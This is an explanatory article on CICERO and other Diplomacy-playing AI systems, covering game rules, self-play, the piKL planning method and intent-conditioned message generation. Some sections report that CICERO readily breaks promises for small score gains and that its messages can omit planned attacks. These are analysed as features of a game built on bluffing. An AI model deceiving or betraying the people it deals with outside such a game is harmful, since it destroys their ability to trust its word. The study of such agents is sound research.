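# CICERO and language-model agents in Diplomacy and other negotiation games

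## The game of Diplomacy and the problem it sets for AI

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959, and people still play it in person, by email and on websites. It uses no dice or cards. Before every move, the players talk in private and can promise each other anything. They then write their moves in secret and reveal them simultaneously. AI researchers have worked on the game for decades, largely because playing well requires cooperating with rivals.

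The best-known result comes from CICERO, a program built by Meta. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), entered it anonymously in an online league, where it negotiated with people in written English and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Since 2025 researchers have also had general-purpose language models play the game without special training.

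### How the game works

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Six of the powers start with three centres and three units, and Russia starts with four of each. That leaves 12 neutral centres, which players tend to capture in the first few moves. A player can then grow only by taking centres from another player. A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright, but many games end before that, in an agreed draw or at a fixed date.

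Each year of the game has a spring move and a fall move. For each move, a player gives every unit one order: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. A centre changes hands only if a rival's unit occupies it at the end of the fall move. Players therefore usually time a surprise attack to take its first centres in the fall, as Calhamer explained in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975). In winter, they add or remove units to match the number of centres they hold.

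Players negotiate before each spring and fall move. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), negotiations last 15 minutes (30 before the first move), players may go off to talk in twos and threes, and no agreement, even a written one, is binding.

The combat rules make negotiation matter. Every unit has a strength of one, and a region holds only one unit at a time. In the rulebook's simplest example, Germany orders its army in Berlin into Silesia, an empty region, and Russia orders its army in Warsaw into the same place. The armies are equally strong, so neither gets in, which players call a bounce. Russia could block Germany this way every turn. But if Austria has an army in Bohemia, which also borders Silesia, it can give up that army's move to support one of the other two, which then enters Silesia with a strength of two.

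| Germany (army in Berlin) | Russia (army in Warsaw) | Austria (army in Bohemia) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Silesia | Moves to Silesia | Holds | Bounce: nobody enters |
| Moves to Silesia | Moves to Silesia | Supports Berlin to Silesia | Germany enters, two against one |
| Moves to Silesia | Moves to Silesia | Supports Warsaw to Silesia | Russia enters, two against one |
| Moves to Prussia | Moves to Silesia | Supports Berlin to Silesia | Support fails: Russia enters Silesia |

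The last row shows how exact the cooperation has to be. A support order for a moving unit names the unit and its destination, and it counts only if that unit makes that move. Germany and Austria must therefore agree on specific orders, and neither can check what the other has written until all players reveal their orders. Austria may also have promised the same support to Russia. Although only one player can win, Calhamer thought the essence of good play was to be on the larger side whenever two powers attack one.

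Diplomacy can be played with private messages (private press, or simply press), with messages that everybody reads (public press) or with no messages (no-press). No-press players can still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance, but this is a poor substitute for talking. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports how often players' support for another player's unit was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. This support was decisive 7.7% of the time in no-press games, 12.1% with public press and 23.6% with private press. Yet support for other players' units made up a similar share of all support orders in no-press and private-press games, at 14 to 15%. These were different games with different players, so the comparison is not an experiment, but the results are roughly what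 one would expect if the hard part is getting two players' orders to match.

### Policies, values and ways to train them

Diplomacy programs that plan ahead use a policy and a value function. A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a given situation, such as playing one set of orders 60% of the time and another 40%. A value function is a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a given position. Programs use both because there are too many options to list. A player late in the game may have 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which makes roughly 10<sup>24</sup> combinations for a single turn. The program uses its policy to propose a small set of plausible combinations and its value function to evaluate the positions they lead to. In recent programs both are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions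 of adjustable numbers that training fits to examples.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on records of human games to predict what people did. Reinforcement learning has the program act, scores the outcome, and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program practises against copies of itself. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it write.

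### Why self-play is enough for chess

Self-play produced the strongest programs for chess and Go. A good theoretical reason for this is that both are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Calhamer describes a small contest inside Diplomacy that has the same structure. Italy owns Naples and Tunis, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet that can reach either centre. If both fleets head for the same centre, they bounce and Italy keeps both centres. If they head for different centres, Turkey takes one. Let $p$ be the probability that Italy covers Naples, and treat the two centres as equally valuable. An attack on Tunis then succeeds with probability $p$ and an attack on Naples with probability $1-p$, so a Turkish player who has worked out Italy's habits succeeds with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Italy minimises this by choosing $p = 1/2$. Turkey then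 succeeds half the time whichever centre it attacks, and Italy doesn't need to know anything about its opponent.

The minimax theorem guarantees a strategy of this kind in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state it as an equation between two quantities. Write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for the first player's average payoff when the first player picks actions with probabilities $\sigma$ and the second with probabilities $\tau$. Then

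$$\max_{\sigma} \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau) = v = \min_{\tau} \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \tau).$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The two sides are equal, and their common value, $v$, is called the value of the game.

Self-play can find such a strategy because each copy learns to exploit the other's tendencies. If the Italian copy covers Naples too often, the Turkish copy learns to attack Tunis, and the Italian copy has to adjust. Without a correction, the two can keep adapting to each other in an endless cycle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook survey, warns of such cycles in games with hidden information, such as poker. Algorithms with a proof of convergence avoid this problem, for example by averaging the policies from all rounds of training.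 In the Naples example, the average tends towards choosing each option half the time. These algorithms reach, or come arbitrarily close to, a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) notes that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax strategies, so when a game has several, it doesn't matter which one training finds. Given enough computing power, the trained program will not lose on average in a balanced game, even to an opponent with an unfamiliar style.

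### Why it is not enough for Diplomacy

The same need not hold for Diplomacy, even though the game as a whole is zero-sum, with a fixed number of centres to divide among seven players. Hughes and colleagues point out that with more than two players, some of them can gain together at the expense of the rest. Between Germany and Austria the game is in effect general-sum, because their interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and they can benefit from cooperating. Extra players alone need not be a problem, since self-play from scratch was enough to reach superhuman play in six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the CICERO paper that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

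Where players do benefit from cooperating, it matters a great deal which equilibrium the training finds. To return to Silesia, suppose Germany and Austria are now allied and Russia is moving in from Warsaw. Germany can move in with Austria's support, or Austria with Germany's, and either arrangement keeps Russia out. If both allies move, all three armies bounce, and if each supports a move that the other isn't making, Russia takes Silesia. Copies of a program that train together will settle on one arrangement and play it flawlessly, but nothing in the training favours the one that people use. *Learning Existing Social Conventions* gives the example of self-driving cars that learn in simulation never to crash into each other, but all drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they will be used. More computing power doesn't help, because the program already plays well with the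 partners it trained with.

Language makes the problem much worse. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) includes a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which one player sees whether the hand is A or B and can only send the others one of two signals. The two possible codes work equally well, so players from separate training runs can learn opposite codes and misread each other. With free text, the number of possible codes is practically unlimited. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that a program trained from scratch and able to send any message would almost certainly not arrive at English. This fits earlier negotiation experiments, in which agents did well at their task using language that people couldn't interpret.

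Self-play may also never discover the alliance. Hughes and colleagues tested simple learning agents on a game in which three players each pick one of two options. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others split the prize; if all three agree, each gets a third. Suppose one player always picks the first option. The other two would do best to pick the second option together, for a half each, but if only one of them tries it, that player gets nothing. Unless they started out at the alliance, the learners drifted towards copying the fixed player and took a third each. The game has only two actions and no talking, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen in Diplomacy.

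The evidence on conventions comes from Diplomacy itself, in the no-press game. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play alone to train an agent that beat top human players in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, however, one copy scored only 11% against six copies of a program built on human games, where an equal share would be about 14%. Against six copies of an agent from a second run of the same training, it scored only 3 to 8%, depending on which run supplied the lone player.

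### Programs before 2020

For most of the game's history in AI, programmers wrote the strategy by hand. Their programs negotiated, if at all, in fixed message formats for proposing a peace, an alliance or a particular order. DAIDE, a software framework from the hobby community, defined 14 levels of negotiation, the lowest of which allowed no messages. A program called DipBlue used hand-written rules to negotiate and to decide whom to trust. Another, Albert, estimated how likely orders were to succeed and built up trust without messages. Paquette and colleagues then introduced neural networks, training DipNet by behavioural cloning on 156,468 human games. Most of those games had included negotiation, but the data omitted the messages, and DipNet plays only the no-press game, which has no negotiation. It correctly predicted a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. One DipNet playing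 against six copies of Albert won outright in 28.9% of games, while one Albert against six DipNets did so in 5.8%.

Paquette and colleagues also trained DipNet further by self-play. Its overall rating barely changed, and one self-play version among six originals won more often (14.0%) than one original among six self-play versions (6.2%). But it cooperated less effectively. Although it supported other players' units somewhat more often, the share of that support that was decisive fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Later programs, including CICERO, kept self-play but penalised the learner for straying too far from how people play.

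## Predicting human players and choosing a move

On every turn, CICERO predicts which orders the other six players will submit and then chooses its own. Its planner models each player as partly following human habit and partly trying to score well. A method called piKL combines a policy trained on human games, which estimates what people usually do, with a value function, which estimates how good each option is.

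### Why imitation alone is brittle

Behavioural cloning is the obvious way to predict human players. CICERO's cloned policy uses the board, the recent orders and the messages to assign a probability to each likely set of orders. But cloning only captures which messages and orders tend to occur together. Cooperating players in human games send each other many friendly messages, so a cloned policy predicts cooperative orders after many friendly messages, even if the sender is merely talkative.

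Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, found that purely imitative agents were easy to exploit. They ran 280 simulated games per pairing, each with one agent against six copies of another. Against six imitation agents, an agent's score rose almost perfectly in line with the number of messages it sent, and the content of the messages had no visible effect. Removing the filters that block nonsensical messages did not lower the score and sometimes raised it, because more messages got through. Against six copies of CICERO, sending more messages made almost no difference to the score.

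Cloning also reproduces mistakes. In their paper on the no-press agent Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues note that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, cloned policies play worse than the people they imitate.

Self-play alone is also not enough, because it can settle on conventions that people don't share, even when it starts from a policy cloned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues let an agent with this starting point train freely against itself, and its play moved further from human play as training went on.

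### How piKL works

piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the cloned policy as a reference point, the anchor policy. It assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from the anchor. For player $i$, with policy $\pi_i$ and anchor $\tau_i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

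Here $u_i$ is the player's expected final score when the other players follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$. In the games CICERO played, the seven scores add up to 1. A player with 18 centres scores 1. Otherwise, each player's score is proportional to the square of its number of centres, so a player with ten centres scores four times as much as a player with five.

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Roughly, it gives the extra surprise that someone who expected the anchor policy would feel, on average, at seeing orders drawn from $\pi_i$ instead. The formula is

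$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if $\pi$ often picks orders that people rarely give. The anchor strength $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

For fixed policies of the other players, the best policy has a simple form. Write $Q(a)$ for the expected score from playing the set of orders $a$. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't raise $U$, which means that $Q(a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every option. Solving for $\pi$ gives

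$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

piKL multiplies the probability that a person would play each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. If one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, piKL multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e$, or about 2.7.

Suppose that Austria has promised to support Germany, and treat the choice as having only two options. (The numbers are invented.) The anchor policy, having taken in the conversation, gives an 80% chance that Austria keeps the promise and a 20% chance that it breaks it. Keeping the promise has an expected score of 0.20, and breaking it 0.26. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two weights are $0.8 \times e^{2.0} \approx 5.9$ and $0.2 \times e^{2.6} \approx 2.7$, so the predicted chance of keeping is $5.9 / (5.9 + 2.7)$, or about 69%. The prediction depends heavily on $\lambda$:

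| Anchor strength $\lambda$ | Predicted chance that Austria keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.03 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

With a very large $\lambda$, the prediction would return to the anchor's 80%, while with a very small $\lambda$, piKL would predict that Austria will choose the higher-scoring move.

The example holds the other players fixed, but in a real game the value of Austria's support depends on what Germany does, and the value of Germany's move depends on what Austria does. piKL therefore computes all the players' policies together over many rounds. In each round, it estimates how well every option would have done on average against the other players' policies so far, applies the rule above to each player, and updates a running average with the result. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games a version of this process converges to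 the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof doesn't cover Diplomacy, so the case for using piKL there rests mainly on its performance in practice.

### Allowing for different kinds of player

A single $\lambda$ implies that everybody weighs habit against score in the same way. Diplodocus and CICERO instead use a version called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a new $\lambda$ for each player in every round. One interpretation is that there are several types of player, and nobody knows in advance which type they are facing.

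CICERO draws $\lambda$ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In the example, averaging the predictions for these values gives Austria about a 30% chance of keeping its promise. A single $\lambda$ of 0.027 would give the same result. But if breaking the promise were worth an extra 0.20 instead of 0.06, the single $\lambda$ would give a 0.2% chance of keeping it, while the mixture would still give about 17%. The mixture allows for people who pass up a large gain out of loyalty or because they missed it.

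Brown and colleagues also made $\lambda$ larger in positions where the estimated scores varied a lot between simulated continuations, because they had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the outcome is very uncertain. On the first turn they multiplied $\lambda$ by ten so that CICERO would predict and play something like the variety of openings that people use.

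### Training the value function

All of this depends on good estimates of $Q$. CICERO gets them by simulating one turn and applying its value function to the resulting position. The value function predicts all seven players' final scores from the board and the recent orders, without using the messages.

Human games alone are a poor source for these estimates. Brown and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy measure of how good a mid-game position was. Self-play can produce far more data, and piKL can keep that play close to human play.

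However, real players talk, and simulating their conversations throughout training would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Ignoring the effects of talk would give the wrong values. Suppose that Germany has agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and an outsider doesn't know which. To the outsider, France has a 50% chance of moving to each region, and Germany has a 50% chance of supporting each move. A program that draws the two players' orders independently will produce mismatched orders half the time, although the real players' orders would rarely mismatch.

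The solution was to use an anchor policy for all seven players' orders at once. It doesn't read messages, but the human games behind it include many in which players had talked, so it gives matching orders a higher probability than independent draws would. Bakhtin and colleagues call this version of the method CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared". Its rule for a complete combination of orders $a = (a_1, \dots, a_7)$ is

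$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\sum_{i} \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A combination in which France moves to Munich and Germany supports a move to the Ruhr starts with a low $\tau(a)$, so the value terms have to be large enough to offset it.

CICERO's developers couldn't run this rule in full because 35 options per player give more than 10<sup>10</sup> combinations for a single turn. They used an approximation that samples combinations and moves the policy only a small step towards the improved one at each position. In the training games, the program repeatedly estimates the improved joint policy, draws a set of orders from it, and plays them. Meanwhile, one network learns to predict the improved policy and another learns to predict the scores it leads to. The anchor stays the same throughout, which limits how far the play can drift.

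In the simulated games, CICERO scored 32.0% against six imitation agents. When Brown and colleagues replaced its self-play models with a value function trained only on human games, it scored 25.8%. They also compared CoShar-style training, which uses a shared anchor, with self-play that gave each player a separate anchor. Against opponents that coordinated their orders, the shared anchor did significantly better, and the separate anchors hardly improved on imitation. Among agents that acted independently, the separate anchors did better. We would expect these results if the value function learns about coordination from the shared anchor, though all of the opponents were programs.

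### CICERO's turn, step by step

CICERO first narrows each player's options to 35 sets of orders. It samples 30 sets from the anchor policy, which takes the messages as input. Sampling from that policy is slow and can miss good but unusual moves, so CICERO also draws up to 1,024 sets from the faster policy trained through self-play and takes the 30 most likely. From the combined candidates, it keeps the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor policy.

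Next, CICERO predicts each of the other players separately. Conversations are private, so each prediction has to account for which messages that player has seen. If CICERO is playing Italy and has told Austria that it will move to Venice, that should affect its prediction of Austria's orders, but France doesn't know about the plan and can't react to it. CICERO therefore runs DiL-piKL six times, each time between itself and one other player, with anchor policies based on their conversation. Each run takes 256 rounds. In every round, the self-play policy generates plausible orders for the remaining five players, given the pair's orders.

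CICERO has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. A promise makes the promised orders more likely under the anchor policy, and piKL then raises or lowers that probability according to how well those orders would serve the player who made it. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and has proposed calling it off:

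- England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic. CICERO puts the chance that England goes at 85% and plans to withdraw.
- England answers that it can't trust CICERO. CICERO now puts the chance of an attack at about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast and plans an attack of its own.
- England agrees to leave, but only if CICERO moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. That would leave CICERO too exposed, so it plans to withdraw the fleet and keep the armies where they are.

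The six separate predictions still don't account for coordination among the other players. CICERO corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of their orders and weighting each one by its probability under the joint self-play policy, divided by the probability it would have if each player acted independently under that policy. In the earlier example, each of the four pairings of a French move with German support would make up about 25% of the samples. If the joint policy gives each matching pair 48% and each mismatched pair 2% (again, invented numbers), the weights are 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 and 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. Mismatches then make up 4% of the weighted total instead of half.

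Finally, CICERO chooses its own orders. It picks the set that maximises

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + 0.003 \log \tau_i(a_i),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is now the weighted prediction for everybody else. The first term is the expected score, and the second favours orders that a person would be likely to play after the same conversation. With the factor at 0.003, the second term matters only when the scores are close.

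If CICERO were in Austria's place in the earlier example, the anchor would give keeping the promise a probability of 0.8 and betrayal 0.2, a difference worth $0.003 \times \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 0.004$. CICERO would therefore favour any betrayal that gains more than about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the betrayal in the example gains 6. Even if the anchor gave a 99% chance of keeping the promise, a gain of 1.4 points would be enough. So this rule does very little to make CICERO keep its promises, and because the value function takes no messages as input, it accounts for a lost reputation only as far as the board and recent orders reflect it.

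CICERO deliberately uses a lower $\lambda$ to choose its own move than it uses, on average, to predict other players. Larger values suit prediction because people follow habits and act on what they have said. CICERO's own aim is to respond well to those people, which sometimes means making a move they wouldn't. It replans whenever it sends or receives a message and submits the latest plan when the turn ends. This planning covers only the current turn and doesn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

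### The evidence from no-press games

Much of this design comes from agents that played without messages, where researchers could test the planning on its own.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues built the first, SearchBot, by adding planning to a cloned policy (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). They trained the policy on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot takes a short list of likely orders for every player and searches for an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will follow the cloned policy on later turns. The search uses regret matching, which repeatedly shifts each player towards orders that would have done better in earlier iterations. Human data shapes the short list and the assumed play on later turns, but SearchBot has no penalty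 for departing from human play.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, against a human average of 14.3%. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Much of its strength came from planning. Against six copies of DipNet, the earlier imitation program, the cloned policy scored 20.2% without planning, while SearchBot scored 51.1%.

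Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three programs. The experts played 35 games against each program, facing six copies of it in every game. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new cloned policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. They always played SearchBot last, so practice should, if anything, have helped them against it. A program trained to exploit a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot scored at least 42% against six copies of that imitation, so SearchBot's style of play probably had weaknesses that the experts didn't find.

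The next agent was DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play alone. It played 26 games against top players of the two-player version, France against Austria, who were allowed unlimited practice against it beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is much the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a statistical correction for luck. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, so it was still well short of the unbeatable strategy that exists in theory.

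DORA did poorly in seven-player games against other programs, but those results didn't show how it would do with people. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in 2022, in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

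Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, which trains by self-play with DiL-piKL in place of DORA's unpenalised search. Diplodocus-Low trained with a wider range of anchor strengths than Diplodocus-High, including a much weaker one. During games, both used $\lambda$ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict other players and, after the first turn, a value of 0.0001 to choose their own orders. The remaining agent, BRBot, learned the best response to players who follow the cloned policy. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games. It adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the country each participant played.

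| Participant | Rank | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is about 14 points, nearly three times its standard error. This is good evidence that self-play needs human data in seven-player Diplomacy, at least with the methods of the time. The other comparisons are less certain. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, and two people who played only one or two games had higher averages. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

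The tournament also does not settle whether it was worth modelling people as partly seeking a good score, because BRBot, which treats them as purely imitating past play, finished only a few points behind Diplodocus. Games among programs give better evidence. Against a varied population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. There is some reason to think the difference carries over to people. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

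## Turning planned moves into messages

CICERO's planner produces orders, and a language model turns them into messages that might persuade other players to go along. In a simple example from Meta AI's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), CICERO is playing France and plans for England to support a French army into Burgundy. The language model drafts a message asking whether England is willing to give that support. CICERO then runs the draft through several filters and sends it only if it passes.

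### The language model and its data

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers started with R2C2, a model trained to restore damaged passages of internet text, and trained it further on human Diplomacy games. Bakhtin and colleagues report in the CICERO paper that they had 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included messages. Those games contained a total of 12,901,662 messages.

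The model was trained to predict each message from what its sender knew at the time. It received the sender's conversations with all six other players, the current position and the recent orders. It also received some details about the game and the sender's rating on a scale from one to five. During play, CICERO always sets the rating to five, so that the model imitates roughly the best 20% of players.

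The model writes a message one word or part of a word at a time, giving a probability to every option for what comes next. CICERO draws at random from the most likely options, which together make up 90% of the probability. Drafts written from the same plan therefore differ, so CICERO can produce several and discard the bad ones.

The model's input includes its own earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message makes more of them likely. The first message of a game was especially difficult because the model had no conversation to continue. The developers had Diplomacy experts write friendly opening messages and inserted two of them, addressed to other players, into the conversation history. In a test by Brown and colleagues, people compared 121 pairs of opening messages and preferred the one written with these samples 73% of the time.

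### What an intent is

A model trained only on human messages can sound like a Diplomacy player while proposing an illegal or bad move. CICERO's developers therefore gave their model another input, the intent, which is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. In the Burgundy example, the intent contains the orders for all of France's units, including the move to Burgundy, and for all of England's, including the support. It also contains likely orders for both players up to the next movement turn.

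A message has intent $z$ if $z$ is the most likely set of orders for its sender and recipient, assuming they exchange no further messages. With intents, the model learns $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of the message $y$ given the conversation and the board, $x$, and the intent, rather than just $p(y \mid x)$. During a game, CICERO can then supply the $z$ that the message should be about.

This leaves most of the strategy to the planner. It considers only legal orders and has already estimated how good they are, so the language model mainly puts them into words. An intent is also easy to record because it is just a list of orders. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) logged CICERO's intents in 24 games with people and used them to see when another player's message had changed CICERO's plans.

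Bakhtin and colleagues also considered richer intents, which could have specified the tone of a message, the moves of a third player or which of the planned moves to discuss. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to give the language model a combination unlike anything in its training data.

### Finding the intents behind old messages

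To train the model this way, the developers needed an intent for every message in the human games. The records contain the messages and the final orders, but not what the players intended as they wrote. The orders that the two players submitted at the end of the turn are an easy substitute, but they give the wrong intent if the sender was lying or if the players changed their plans later in the conversation.

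Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a short conversation. England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French unit in Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. England's final order is therefore to support a move from Belgium to Holland, but its first message was about helping the French unit stay in Belgium. If many labels were wrong in this way, the language model would learn that intents predict messages poorly and would rely on them less.

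The developers instead trained a second model to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation, and used its predictions as the intents. They took several steps to make these predictions match the content of each message.

First, they removed turns in which somebody had probably lied. They had no labels for lies, which researchers need when they train a lie detector directly. Instead, they used an early version of the dialogue model to estimate how likely the players would be to start the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". Brown and colleagues define the lie score of a turn as

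$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the turn's conversation, $s_{t+1}$ is the situation at the start of the next turn and $M$ is a list of accusations. $P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$ is the probability that player $i$ would send accusation $m$ to player $j$. The formula adds up the probabilities of the accusations for each pair of players and takes the highest total as the turn's score. The developers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the order predictor on the rest.

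To label a message, the developers then cut off the conversation right after it, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the prediction. They gave the predictor all the sender's conversations up to that point when it predicted the sender's orders, but only the conversation between the two players when it predicted the recipient's. Finally, they added an invented exchange in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders," which led the predictor to treat the message's proposal as agreed. In the conversation about Belgium, the predictor would now label England's first message with an order to support the French unit where it stands.

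The developers tested the method on 194 messages, for which they had written down the orders by hand. A message asking for a move from Munich to Burgundy, for instance, got the label "army in Munich moves to Burgundy". They counted how often the predicted intent contained the orders on the label:

| Order predictor | Predictions containing the labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
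| With the invented agreement added | 93% |
| With suspected lies removed from the training data | 97% |

The last step added only about eight correct messages, so the benefit of removing suspected lies is less certain than the overall gain. The test also covers only the orders a message mentions, while an intent includes orders for every unit.

### Choosing an intent during a game

When CICERO writes a message, its own half of the intent is the set of orders it plans to play. This helps it coordinate and keeps its messages close to its plans, but it has two drawbacks. The message may reveal something the recipient can use against CICERO, such as which centre it is about to attack. Also, people rarely announce an attack to the victim, so the model's training data contains few messages with hostile intents.

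The recipient's half is the set of orders that CICERO wants to suggest or expects the recipient to play. CICERO considers only sets that have at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely set under each of two predictions. One is the piKL prediction of what the recipient will do. The other comes from a model that imitates people's intents and estimates which orders a person would likely have in mind when writing the next message. CICERO then chooses the set that gives it the highest expected score, assuming that it plays its own planned orders.

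Suppose that CICERO, as France, plans to move to Burgundy, and England has an army in Belgium. (The numbers are invented, and each row stands for a complete set of English orders.)

| England's army in Belgium | piKL prediction | Imitation of human intents | Expected score for CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 50% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Supports France into Burgundy | 30% | 20% | 0.21 |
| Moves to the Ruhr | 15% | 15% | 0.19 |
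| Goes to London by convoy across the North Sea | 2% | 3% | 0.24 |

The cut-offs here are 5% and 6%, which rule out the last option, even though it would suit CICERO best because it would leave Belgium open to France.

Of the other options, support has the highest expected score. England is more likely to hold but might agree to give support, so CICERO asks for it.

piKL can also help CICERO find proposals that people might overlook. Because it allows for players who care mostly about their score, it gives a reasonable probability to orders that would benefit England even if people seldom play them. If no set of orders passes both tests, CICERO uses the most likely one from the model that imitates people's intents. That model also supplies both players' orders for future turns.

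### How the intent changes the message

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect with a position in which CICERO plays England. They gave the language model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each one:

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance of taking Belgium and asks for help in Denmark next year |
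| Convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks about the plan for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will bounce Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an army in Norway |

The messages to France follow the plan closely, changing from a request for support to an offer of it. But the message to Russia is identical in the last two rows, although England is attacking Russia in only one of them. In that row, the move to the Barents Sea is mentioned in the message to Germany but not in the one to Russia. So an intent influences what a message says about the planned moves, but the message can leave some of them out.

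To measure the effect, the developers compared CICERO's dialogue model with two simpler versions. One saw only the conversation, and the other also saw the board and the recent orders but received no intent. Two expert players rated messages from each model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Model | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
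| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the game state and an intent (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

"High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average person would write. Both raters co-wrote the paper. They knew that models had written all the messages, but not which model had written each one. They had also picked interesting situations from human games outside the training data, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary positions.

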